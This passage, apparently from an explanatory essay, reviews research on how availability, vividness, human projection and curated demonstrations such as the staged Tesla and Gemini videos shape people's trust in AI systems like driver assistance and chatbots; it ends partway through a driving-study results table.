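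Their experiment with famous names is closer to the case of rescue clips. Participants listened to a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, while others had the sexes reversed. Some participants wrote down the names they could remember, which averaged 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. The rest judged whether the list had more men or more women. Of these 99 people, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

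Many participants answered wrongly, but each person's error may have been small. The lists were almost evenly balanced, so even a slight bias towards the famous names would produce a wrong answer. Participants recalled 65 percent of the famous names and 42 percent of the others. At those rates, people given a list of 10 famous names and 29 obscure ones would remember six or seven of the famous names and about twelve of the others, and would answer correctly. They would answer wrongly only if famous names made up between about 40 and 50 percent of the list.

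The same rates give a rough estimate of how much memory could distort a judgement of reliability. Suppose someone hears about every dangerous event a system meets, the system handles 90 percent of them, and saves have the same advantage in memory over failures as famous names had over obscure ones. Saves would then make up 93 percent of what the person remembers, and a failure rate of one in 10 would look like one in 15. This is a real error, but it is too small to make a mediocre system look nearly perfect. A dramatic video may have a much bigger advantage in memory than a famous name, however.

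In another of Tversky and Kahneman's studies, the distortion was indeed modest. Participants heard pairs of personality traits, each between one and four times, and estimated how often each pair had occurred. Their estimates were accurate on the whole, but somewhat higher for traits that seem to belong together, such as "kind" and "honest", than for unrelated traits they had heard equally often. The participants who compared letters made much larger errors. For each of the five consonants, their median estimate was that it appears as the first letter of a word twice as often as the third.

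Outside the laboratory, people judge without a full list of cases. Tversky and Kahneman imagined a clinician judging whether a patient is likely to attempt suicide. The clinician recalls past patients who did, because they are memorable, notices that nearly all of them were severely depressed, and concludes that a severely depressed patient is likely to make an attempt. But the clinician needs to know what proportion of severely depressed patients make an attempt, and those who never did are hard to recall. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that if only one case comes to mind, the judgement may depend mainly on how much the present case resembles it. Likewise, a driver who remembers one clip of a car dodging a truck might consider whether the road ahead looks like the road in the clip, but not how often cars in that position failed to dodge.

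A study of causes of death suggests that errors of this kind occur in everyday beliefs. According to Read the Sequences' *Availability*, Lichtenstein and colleagues found in 1978 that people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease did, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. People also thought homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. An obvious explanation is that people talk more about murders, but someone who hears mostly about murders has a biased sample and would go wrong even with a perfect memory. The selection effect that distorts collections of rescue clips therefore explains the study's results at least as well as availability does.

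### Ease of recall against the number of examples

In the study with famous names, participants may have relied either on how easily the famous names came to mind or on how many of them they remembered. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) tested these two explanations in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*. They asked 40 students at a German university to describe either six or twelve occasions. Some students described times they had behaved assertively, and the others described times they had behaved unassertively. Most people find it easy to think of six examples and hard to think of twelve. The students then rated their own assertiveness on a scale from 1 to 10.

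Students who had just described six of their own assertive acts rated their assertiveness at 6.3 on average, while those who had described twelve averaged 5.2. Describing unassertive acts had the opposite effect, and ratings averaged 5.2 after six examples and 6.2 after twelve. If the students had judged by the number of examples, both patterns would have been reversed. Those who struggled to find twelve examples of their own timidity apparently concluded that they could not be very timid.

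With only nine or ten students in each group, this pattern fell just short of statistical significance. It reached significance in a second experiment with 158 students, although the differences were only about half a point on a nine-point scale. Schwarz and colleagues also considered whether people asked for twelve examples had run out of good ones and ended with weak ones that diluted the rest. Two judges rated some participants' last two examples and found those from the longer lists no weaker.

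The researchers told some students that most people found the task easy and others that most people found it hard. They expected this to change how much the students read into their own difficulty, but it had no significant effect. They had more success in a third experiment. When participants were given a reason to attribute the ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, it no longer influenced how assertive they thought they were.

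These students were judging their own characters, which differs from judging how often something happens. *The availability heuristic revisited* describes an experiment in which 28 students estimated frequency. Those who believed an irrelevant feature of the situation was helping them remember gave the lowest estimates, and those who believed it was hindering them gave the highest. So people seem to allow for an outside influence on their memory if they are aware of it.

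Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined studies on ease of retrieval and found a medium-sized effect. It shrank by up to a third when they corrected for publication bias, journals' tendency to publish positive results and reject null ones. The feeling of ease explained only part of the effect, so people do not judge frequency by that feeling alone.

If these findings carry over to rescue clips, a viewer who instantly thinks of two rescues may feel that they are common. Another viewer who tries to list a dozen and gets stuck after four may feel that they are rare, despite having thought of twice as many. Someone who realises that they remember a clip because an app has shown it to them six times might discount it, much as the 28 students discounted help with remembering, but people may not notice such a cause while scrolling.

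### Whether vivid messages persuade more

The usual definition of vividness comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross. In 1980 they described vivid information as likely to hold our attention and excite the imagination because it is "emotionally interesting", concrete and full of imagery, and close to us in time, place or the senses. They argued that it influences people's inferences and actions more than dull information does. A dashcam clip fits the definition well because it shows the driver's view a second before a crash.

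Two years later, Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and judged the effect "weak if existent at all". Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, quote that verdict and describe a possible reason why the effect seems obvious. In two experiments from 1988, Collins and colleagues found that participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, although the vivid messages did not change their attitudes any more. The belief that vividness persuades may be partly an illusion. Researchers who ask viewers how convincing they find a rescue clip could therefore get high ratings for one that changed nobody's mind. The finding is also a reason not to assume that a popular clip has misled everyone else.

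*Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* (Smith and Shaffer, 2000) sets out some fair complaints that supporters of the idea had about the early experiments. Researchers often varied vividness crudely, for example by comparing a recording with a printed text, and most did not check whether participants found the supposedly vivid version more vivid. People in a laboratory also know they should pay attention. In ordinary life a message has to compete for attention, and vividness ought to help it do so.

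Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, tested the argument about attention and found the opposite. They arranged for some participants to come across a message seemingly by chance, with no instruction to concentrate on it. For these participants, the vivid version was less memorable and less persuasive than the dull one. The colourful language and striking metaphors seemed to distract from the message's argument.

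Smith and Shaffer suspected that Frey and Eagly had used images that didn't suit their messages. One message argued that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats, and its vivid version called the terrorists "foaming martyrs", an image that might make passengers want to know about the threat. To test this idea, Smith and Shaffer gave 45 students a message about the dangers of smoking, drinking and overeating. The plain version stated that alcohol slows reactions and makes accidents more likely. One vivid version used images that suited the message, such as "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", and another used irrelevant ones, such as reactions slowed "to a snail's pace". Students remembered 6.5 arguments on average when the images suited the message. They remembered 4.2 when the images were irrelevant, about as many as with no images.

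This study tested memory rather than persuasion, and it used printed text. If the result holds for video, footage of a swerve should help viewers remember that the car swerved, but not the type of road, the speed or which function was switched on. The footage might even distract them from a caption explaining these details.

Vividness may also affect viewers differently. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, noted that vividness often has no effect on attitudes, but can make them more or less favourable. They proposed that the outcome depends on whether the thoughts it brings to mind are favourable. An owner who watches a clip of a rescue may think of other times the car did well, while a sceptic may think of crashes in the news. The clip could then make the owner more trusting and the sceptic less so, and a researcher who measured only average trust would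 see no change.

### Forty-three experiments combined

Blondé and Girandola tried to settle the dispute by pooling 43 experiments with a total of 7,575 participants. On average, vivid messages were more persuasive than dull ones, with an effect size *d* of 0.31 for attitudes and 0.39 for intentions. The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If trust ratings for a car had a standard deviation of two points on a ten-point scale, a *d* of 0.31 would mean a difference of about 0.6 points.

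| Experiments included | *d* for attitudes | *d* for intentions | Share of the dull-message group with a less favourable attitude than the average person in the vivid-message group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 0.39 | 62% |
| Without small experiments | 0.22 | 0.32 | 59% |
| Without outliers | 0.17 | 0.22 | 57% |

The last column depends on the assumption that attitudes follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. If vividness had no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

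Blondé and Girandola call their findings "strongly reliable" because the effect remains above zero after these exclusions, but without the outliers it is little more than half as large. They also repeated the analysis without the experiments in which vividness had backfired, but this doesn't support their claim, because removing those experiments can only raise the average.

Publication bias could have inflated the average further. With 20 people in each group, a difference has to reach a *d* of about 0.64 to be statistically significant. If journals printed only significant results in favour of vividness, every published experiment of that size would report an effect of at least 0.64, even if the true effect were 0.2. Blondé and Girandola plotted the size of each effect against the experiment's precision and got the lopsided pattern that publication bias tends to produce. A formal test for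 this pattern fell just short of significance. They concluded that bias was unlikely, but a few dozen very mixed experiments cannot support a conclusion that firm.

Another problem is that Blondé and Girandola left out some experiments in which vividness reportedly made no significant difference, because the researchers had not given the averages needed to calculate an effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 such experiments are missing from the 37 on attitudes and that their true average effect is zero. If every experiment counts equally, adding them would reduce *d* from 0.31 to 0.20, or from 0.17 to 0.10 in the set without outliers.

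Individual results varied widely, from −0.46 to 1.82 for attitudes, so the average is a poor guide to any particular clip's effect.

Nisbett and Ross thought that vivid information persuades people partly because it is easier to remember, which would make availability the cause of the vividness effect. Blondé and Girandola found larger effects where participants remembered more of the message, but only eight of the experiments on attitudes had usable figures for recall. Shedler and Manis tested the explanation more directly in 1986. In one experiment, they showed participants a series of names, each with the person's university (Yale or Stanford), and added photographs to some. The photographs affected both what people remembered and their estimates of how many students came from each university. But when Shedler and Manis modelled the causes statistically, they found no sign that the change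 in memory had produced the change in the estimates.

Their experiment is unusually relevant to rescue clips because participants estimated a proportion, as a driver does when judging how often a car handles a situation safely. It also suggests that reminding people of forgotten failures might not be enough to undo a clip's effect. If vividness does not work through memory, a viewer could forget the clip and still trust the car more than before.

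### Stories against statistics

Viewers often have to weigh a rescue clip against a statistic, such as crashes per million miles. Three of the pooled experiments compared a story with statistics directly, and no single rule about stories and numbers would have predicted all three results. In one, with 190 American students, the story did very slightly worse (*d* = −0.08 for attitudes). In another, in which 181 students read online reviews, the story did slightly better (*d* = 0.12). In the third, which tested a health message on 118 Dutch internet users, the story did far better (*d* = 2.22 for intentions).

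Other choices in writing a message are just as unpredictable. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to tell a story. The better option's average advantage was typically a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly a *d* of 0.2. O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated prediction intervals, the range in which the result of the next similar study would probably fall. These typically included both positive and negative values, so the option that does better on average may well do worse next time. Specifying the conditions that ought to favour one option did not remove this uncertainty.

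If a story and a table of figures persuade people about equally, both may have persuaded them a great deal, so a small difference between the two does not show that the story had little effect. A rescue clip could raise trust substantially without raising it more than good crash statistics would.

A clip can change people's estimates without misleading them, so to find out whether it distorts judgement, researchers need to know how much those estimates should have changed. They could give every participant the same text record of 1,000 dangerous events, one line per event, of which a car handled 950. One group would also see a video of a save from the record, another would see a video of a failure, and the rest would get only the text. A day later, all of them would estimate how many of the next 100 dangerous events the car will handle. The right answer is about 95 in every group, so a higher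 average among those who saw the save would be a distortion. Asking participants what they remembered of the record would help to show whether memory was responsible.

The text would have to include everything the video reveals about the car, or people who saw the video might have a good reason to answer differently. If the true effect is a *d* of 0.17, the experiment would also need about 540 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

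### When the memorable case is a crash

Availability and vividness should apply to failures as well as successes, so a widely reported crash could leave people with too little trust. In the earlier example, a system handled 99 percent of dangers, but failures were ten times as likely as saves to reach the public, so saves made up only 91 percent of the cases people saw. If people also remember failures better than saves, by the same margin as they remembered famous names better than obscure ones, saves would make up 87 percent of the cases they remember. The excellent system would then look worse than the mediocre one, which handles 90 percent of dangers.

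Losing trust after a crash is sometimes justified, since a failure of the driver's own car is strong evidence that the car is unreliable. News of a crash elsewhere in the country is much weaker evidence, because even an excellent system would fail often enough across a whole fleet to produce many news stories. Someone who reacts to the news as if their own car had failed is overreacting.

That overreaction may not come from how vivid the crash is or how easily it is recalled. The person may not have considered how many cars are on the road, in which case they would make the same mistake after reading one dull sentence about the crash. A survey that finds lower trust after a crash cannot show which of these caused it, or whether the lower trust is more accurate.

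A single crash can also reveal a particular weakness, especially after an investigation. The 2016 crash in Florida showed that Tesla had not designed its emergency braking for crossing traffic. Drivers could rightly have learned from this one memorable case to watch more carefully at junctions. But if they had turned off emergency braking altogether, they would have lost protection against rear-end collisions, which the system usually prevented in tests.

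Rescues may gain more from vividness than crashes do. Blondé and Girandola found that vividness had a larger effect on attitudes when the topic was positive. But all the experiments they classed as positive were about selling a product or service, while most of the negative ones were about health risks, so the difference may be between advertisements and warnings rather than between good and bad news. A rescue clip somewhat resembles an advertisement, and a crash report somewhat resembles a warning, but neither is a close match.

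## Inferring general ability from one impressive success

People can misplace their trust in an AI system even when their memory is accurate and they have seen no exciting clip. Joshua Brown's Tesla did not brake for a trailer stretched across the road ahead, but anyone who watches a car dodge a merging truck may reasonably expect it to detect such a trailer. A person who can dodge the truck in a split second can almost certainly see the trailer.

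Human projection is the mistake of assuming that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI. It leads people to treat one difficult success as evidence that the AI can do many easier tasks. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) formally models this reasoning and tests it on mathematics problems and a parenting chatbot. The results show how people reason from a performance, but the paper did not study cars or rescues, so applying them to a dashcam clip is an extrapolation.

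### Why a hard success counts for more

In the model, an observer assumes that a performer has one level of ability and each task has one level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The observer also assumes that success on a hard task is more informative about ability than failure is, and that the reverse is true of an easy task. Examiners use models of this kind to score school tests.

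Suppose a strong pupil solves 90 percent of easy problems and 40 percent of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 60 percent of easy problems and 10 percent of hard ones. A teacher who thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak sees one answer and applies Bayes' rule.

| Answer the teacher sees | New chance that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|
| Easy problem, right | 60% |
| Hard problem, right | 80% |
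| Easy problem, wrong | 20% |
| Hard problem, wrong | 40% |

After a pupil solves one hard problem, the teacher should also expect the pupil to solve 84 percent of easy problems, up from 75 percent, because pupils who can do hard mathematics can nearly always do easy mathematics.

Dreyfuss and Raux then add projection. They treat the difficulty that an observer perceives for an AI as a weighted average:

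perceived difficulty = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × difficulty for the AI

If *λ* is 0, the observer judges the AI by how hard a problem is for the AI, and if *λ* is 1, by how hard it is for a person. Projection does no harm when these two difficulties match. But if a program is as likely to solve problems people find hard as ones they find easy, a right answer to a hard problem is no more informative than a right answer to an easy one. A teacher who jumps to 80 percent has then overreacted.

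A driver could make the same inference. In the earlier example, one save should have raised the driver's confidence from 50 percent to 52, but someone who sees the swerve as a feat of skill may raise it much further. Quick reactions are hard for people but easy for computers, whereas computers had trouble recognising the side of a trailer, which people do easily.

### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

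For their experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It solved 82 percent, compared with 67 percent for the average person. But it failed about one problem in five at every level of difficulty, including the problems that almost everyone got right.

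Next, 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person would do on ten problems, and 911 people predicted how ChatGPT would do. Participants tried each problem themselves before giving their prediction as a percentage. People expected ChatGPT to solve about 90 percent of the easiest problems and 65 percent of the hardest, compared with about 85 and 30 percent in the group judging a person.

The slope for ChatGPT may be gentler simply because participants thought it was better at mathematics than people are, rather than because they projected only partly. Among participants judging a person, the most optimistic tenth had a slope almost as gentle.

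Predictions for ChatGPT averaged 80 percent, very close to its true score. Like Ben in the worked example, participants were well calibrated overall but badly calibrated case by case, because they trusted ChatGPT too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

In the next part, participants saw whether the performer had solved one problem and then revised their prediction for another. The researchers estimated that a success on a hard problem raised expectations of ChatGPT about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered expectations about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

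The 13 points may overstate the effect of projection. Dreyfuss and Raux raise the possibility that some participants reasoned directly from one hard problem to a similar one, without considering general ability, because the problem they had to predict was always hard. For failures, this reasoning would work against the predicted pattern, which still appeared, so the smaller figure is better evidence of projection.

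The model they tested is now very old, and its score can't be used to judge current systems. The finding is that participants judged the model by how hard the tasks would be for humans, even though that didn't predict how well the model would do.

### Sixty chances to learn

People might drop the assumption once they have used a system for a while. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by having participants assign 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI and showing them whether their choice succeeded. Half the problems were easy for people, who solved 78 percent of them, and half were hard for people, who solved 23 percent. The AI solved 66 percent of each kind, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

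At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. In one group, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. In the other, it was a "black box" that the instructions described without human terms. The researchers expected the human-like features to encourage projection.

| Final decision | Morgan (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
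|---|---|---|
| AI for both kinds of problem | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems, people for easy ones | 55% | 73% |

Both differences were statistically significant. The black-box description also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in choosing AI for everything remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box group also chose AI for everything less often. However, that group did not make the best choice more often, apparently because many participants had misjudged which problems people found harder. For the second sample, the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school".

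Projection was probably not the only reason that people chose AI for everything. Someone who split the 30 easy problems evenly between people and the AI would see the AI do at least as well roughly one time in four by luck. Choosing AI for everything also lowered the expected score only slightly, to an average of 13.2 right answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best policy and 10.1 for choosing people for everything. Luck and the small loss cannot easily explain the gap between the groups, but they may explain much of the 15 percent who over-adopted even the black box.

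According to the theory, someone who projects fully should never settle on a mixture, because they would infer that an AI that beats people at one kind of problem has more ability and so will beat them at the other. Yet even in the Morgan group, 55 percent chose the mixture. Most people evidently learned that the AI's ability was uneven, or never fully assumed otherwise.

Dreyfuss and Raux also work out how full projection would affect adoption as an AI improves. At first, people would rely on the AI too little, because its failures on easy tasks would put them off and delay adoption. Once it did well enough overall, they would adopt it for everything, including tasks that people still did better, and so rely on it too much.

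### Errors that no person would make

The third study used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it typically gives good advice about something else. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

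Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful chatbot answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw mistakes that other parents had rated as fairly reasonable, and half saw equally useless but less reasonable ones. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75 percent more after the less reasonable mistakes. Only 39 percent of that group then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 percent of the group that saw the less reasonable mistakes used the chatbot (about 6 people), compared with 3.3 percent of the other group (about 15).

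The two groups judged the same chatbot, so the difference in trust cannot reflect a difference in reliability. The chatbot was usually accurate, so in this case projection led people to underrate it. Projection may also make people too forgiving of plausible mistakes, which are the ones they are most likely to act on.

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection irrational, because most users know little about how an AI works and human performance is a natural place to start. Someone who ignored human performance and learned about every task separately would avoid the error, but might learn so slowly that they missed out on a useful tool.

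### How far one answer carries

One impressive success does not raise people's expectations of an AI on every task. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people generalising about a language model. They asked each participant how likely the model was to answer a question correctly, showed its response to a different question, and then asked about the first question again. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects including law, mathematics and literature. For most randomly drawn pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate.

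The researchers then focused on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, and trained a small language model to predict when this would happen. The average predicted chance of a change was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. The predictions also suggested that a right answer to a basic question about colour would have little effect on people's confidence in chemistry answers, while a wrong one would have more. The teacher's table shows the same pattern, with failure on an easy question counting for much more than success.

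Vafa and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the more capable model does worse in use. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no errors. A user impressed by the second model gives it all three kinds of problem and, if they are equally common, gets one wrong answer in three.

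They also report that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes are costly. When stakes are high enough that a user should want 99 percent certainty, the trained predictor's estimates of people's expectations matched GPT-4's results worst of the eight models tested. But the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the study didn't observe people deciding whether to use GPT-4. The hypothetical case shows that the problem can happen, but these scores are weak evidence that it is common.

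People may infer more about an AI's ability at other tasks from a longer record than from a single answer. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, and set its accuracy separately for each task. Someone whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider it rational to start afresh with each task, but some carry-over makes sense if systems that are good at one task tend to be good at others.

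If people generalise about cars in the same way, a clip of a car swerving to avoid a crash should barely raise their trust in a chatbot's tax advice, but it could make them trust the car much more at junctions. People think of driving as a single skill and issue a single licence for it.

### An experiment that found no clear difference

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected failures on easy tasks to discourage use more than failures on hard ones. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, which were either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

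Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a prize of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The rules rewarded bidding what the chance was worth to them. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen the tool fail on easy tasks bid only about a cent less than those who had seen it fail on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

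The result does not rule out an effect large enough to matter. Four extra failures lowered bids by only six cents, so a one-cent difference is more than half the effect of one extra failure. Given the margin of error, the true difference could be three cents, or the effect of about two extra failures out of ten.

The result also does not clearly contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, because their participants saw one success or one failure. In the diagram experiment, everyone saw attempts at the same ten diagrams, so people who saw more failures on easy diagrams also saw more successes on hard ones. In the teacher's table, a wrong answer to an easy problem divides the odds that a pupil is strong by four, and a right answer to a hard problem multiplies them by four. Together they leave the teacher at 50 percent, as do a right answer to the easy problem and a wrong answer to the hard one. In the Rasch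 model, the simplest that examiners use, only the number of right answers matters once everyone has taken the same test. Someone who projected fully could therefore have bid the same in both conditions.

Ten examples also give people a chance to notice that the tool is not like a person. With the figures above, only 4 percent of pupils would fail the easy problem and solve the hard one, while 54 percent would solve the easy one and fail the hard one. Anyone who saw a tool repeatedly fail simple diagrams and succeed with complex ones had good reason to stop judging it by human standards. Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors if it is easy to see.

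Several other differences could have hidden an effect:

- The diagrams had between three and seven boxes, a much narrower range of difficulty than the step from fourth-grade to high-school mathematics.
- Participants bid on a mixture of simple and complex diagrams. Those who had learned that the tool failed on simple ones might have bid less for those and more for the others, leaving the average unchanged.
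- A bid also depends on appetite for risk and on confidence in writing a good description. In a questionnaire about how useful AI is in general, easy failures did lower expectations significantly more than hard ones.

Familiarity with AI may matter too. In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues found that among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw it fail at five easy tasks bid significantly less than those who saw it fail at five hard ones. The result needs to be replicated, but it would fit the idea that people project less once they have heard that AI's abilities are uneven.

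### Whether better models make projection safer

Researchers call this unevenness "jagged" intelligence. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) points out that a user needs to know how reliable a model is at the task at hand, not how accurate it is on average. Projection would become harmless if the same tasks were hard for models and people, or if models became so reliable at easy tasks that the difference no longer mattered.

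Evidence on the first possibility is mixed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people. People did best on questions about images and worst on mathematics and rule-following, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

That figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the dataset includes only questions that at least one model failed. Where models are strong, as in logic, question writers have to write trickier questions to make one fail, and people also get trickier questions wrong. Some reversal would therefore appear even if people and models found the same everyday tasks difficult.

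Projection seems to work better on tests that were not designed to catch models out. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on six kinds of task, including vocabulary, arithmetic and rotating shapes in the mind. Tasks that were harder for children tended to be harder for models, and this pattern was stronger for the better models. Within each kind of task, though, a question's difficulty for children was only weakly related to its difficulty for models. Similarly, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between how hard people found word puzzles and how often models missed answers. In these cases, human difficulty is some guide to model difficulty, but a poor one for any particular question.

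AI models can also have large gaps in ability that their general progress does not reveal. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), three people averaged 96 percent on visual puzzles such as counting tangled loops. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 11 percent, and Claude Fable 5 solved under 4 percent despite its strength in reasoning and coding. The companies behind these two models have since released newer ones.

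The second possibility, near-perfect reliability on easy tasks, is closer than it was in 2023, when GPT-3.5 failed about a fifth of easy mathematics problems. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, failed about 2 percent of questions chosen to trip models up. Someone who assumes that a model good at advanced mathematics can also count coffee mugs in a picture will now usually be right.

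The remaining errors are hard to predict, even from success on an almost identical question. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in sets of four that differed only in details. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three questions had 11 failures in total.

Inferring general ability from one impressive success also affects which answers people check. Suppose a model handles 1,000 easy tasks with 98 percent accuracy and 100 hard ones with 90 percent. It makes 20 mistakes on the easy tasks and 10 on the hard ones, so a user who checks only the hard ones will miss two-thirds of the mistakes. Asking the same model again may not reveal them. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try, and allowing it four tries at each question raised that only to 97.9 percent.

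## Demonstrations, advertising and what users are told before first use

Most people who buy a car or sign up for a chatbot have already seen it succeed, because the company selling it showed them. The company can choose the system's most impressive success, and people tend to infer broad ability from it. The company can also rehearse or edit the demonstration, or give the system help that viewers don't see. How much a demonstration shows about reliability therefore depends on how the company produced and chose it.

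### Tests, best runs, staged demonstrations and testimonials

A representative test comes closest to measuring reliability. Testers choose tasks like the ones users will face, decide in advance what counts as success, and report every attempt. A car that failed one test in a hundred would have only a 5 percent chance of passing 300 such tests in a row, so a car that does pass them all probably has a lower failure rate. But the result holds only for conditions like those of the test, so 300 trips on dry motorways would be little evidence of how the car performs in snow.

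A best run is a real performance that somebody picked from many attempts. Suppose a car can finish a difficult route without help only one time in 20. Engineers who film 60 attempts have a 95 percent chance of recording at least one successful run. A car that always finishes the route would give them the same film on the first attempt. The film shows that the car can finish the route, but viewers would need to know the number of attempts to estimate how often it does.

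In a staged or edited demonstration, people have secretly helped the system or altered the record of what it did. Viewers may not know which task the system performed, so the film may not even show that it can do the task they think they saw.

A live demonstration gives a company less room to select a good result, because the audience sees the attempt even if it fails. But the company still picks the task and can rehearse it for weeks. The demonstration is also a single attempt, so a success reveals little about how often the system would succeed.

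Customers with a good story are more eager to give testimonials, and the company decides which ones to publish. An honest customer can also be wrong about the cause, like a driver who credits the car with his own swerve or a patient who credits a chatbot with a recovery it didn't cause. Testimonials can still reveal things that testers didn't think to measure, such as how annoying the alarms are.

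### Two promotional videos

In October 2016, five months after Joshua Brown's death, Tesla published a video of a Model X driving through streets and along a highway to the company's headquarters, then parking itself. According to the opening caption, the person in the driver's seat is there only for legal reasons and the car is driving itself.

Ashok Elluswamy, who later shared the "guardian angel" clip, worked on the software at the time. In July 2022 he testified under oath about the video in a lawsuit over a fatal Model X crash. Reuters reported the testimony in January 2023. The team had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand, which customers' cars could not use. Drivers had taken over during test runs, and the car hit a fence while the team was trying to show it parking itself. Elluswamy said the aim was to portray "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers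 could use in 2016.

If the car completed the final take unaided, the video shows that a Model X with a prepared map could make one particular journey at least once, which was a real achievement for 2016. But a buyer would also want to know how many attempts it took and what the car would do on an unmapped road, and the caption gave no indication of either.

Google's December 2023 video introducing its Gemini models misled viewers in another way. A person draws, moves objects and talks, and Gemini seems to watch and immediately answer aloud. When the person's hand makes the shapes for rock, paper and scissors, Gemini names the game. Google later confirmed that its staff had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. Its post for developers showed that the typed question about the hand shapes included the hint that it was a game. The video's YouTube description disclosed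 that Google had shortened the answers and cut the delays, but not that it had used stills and text.

Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, replied that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what people might build with the model. The outputs may well have been real, but the model was given an easier task than the video suggested. It identified a game from still pictures with a hint, while the video made it seem to recognise the game from a moving hand, unprompted. A viewer who believed the video would have overestimated the model even if it did the easier task perfectly every time.

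Neither case shows how viewers reacted. To test whether a favourable presentation changes what people believe and do, researchers have to vary the presentation and keep the system the same.

### One car under two names

A company can raise expectations just by choosing what to emphasise. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) tested this with 90 drivers from the Washington area who had never used partial driving automation. All drove the same Cadillac. Its Super Cruise system steers and controls speed on mapped highways and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, while a camera checks that they are facing the road. The researchers covered the Cadillac badges and gave the system one of two invented names.

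Some participants learned about "DriveAssist" from material that stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the others learned about "AutonoDrive" from material that stressed what the system could do and how much work it saved. Both versions contained the same important safety information and nothing false, but they differed in wording, pictures and tone. The DriveAssist booklet showed a driver with his hands in his lap near the wheel, and the AutonoDrive booklet showed him smiling with his hands behind his head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until he came to the limitations, which he read quickly and in a flat voice. A third of the participants got a demonstration on the road instead of a booklet or video. In the AutonoDrive version, the demonstrator raised his hands dramatically from the wheel and vouched for the system as a customer would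 in a testimonial.

Afterwards, all but two of the 90 participants knew that they had to pay attention to the road at all times. But the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision in all eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane. In most of these situations, the system probably would not have done enough to prevent one. The group was also more confident in seven of 18 ordinary driving situations, and more willing to eat, drive faster than usual or hold a phone to their ear while using the system.

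Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher in the passenger seat. Near the halfway point, the system handed control back without notice because the car was reaching the end of the mapped area.

| | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Hands away from the wheel, first stretch | 81% | 61% |
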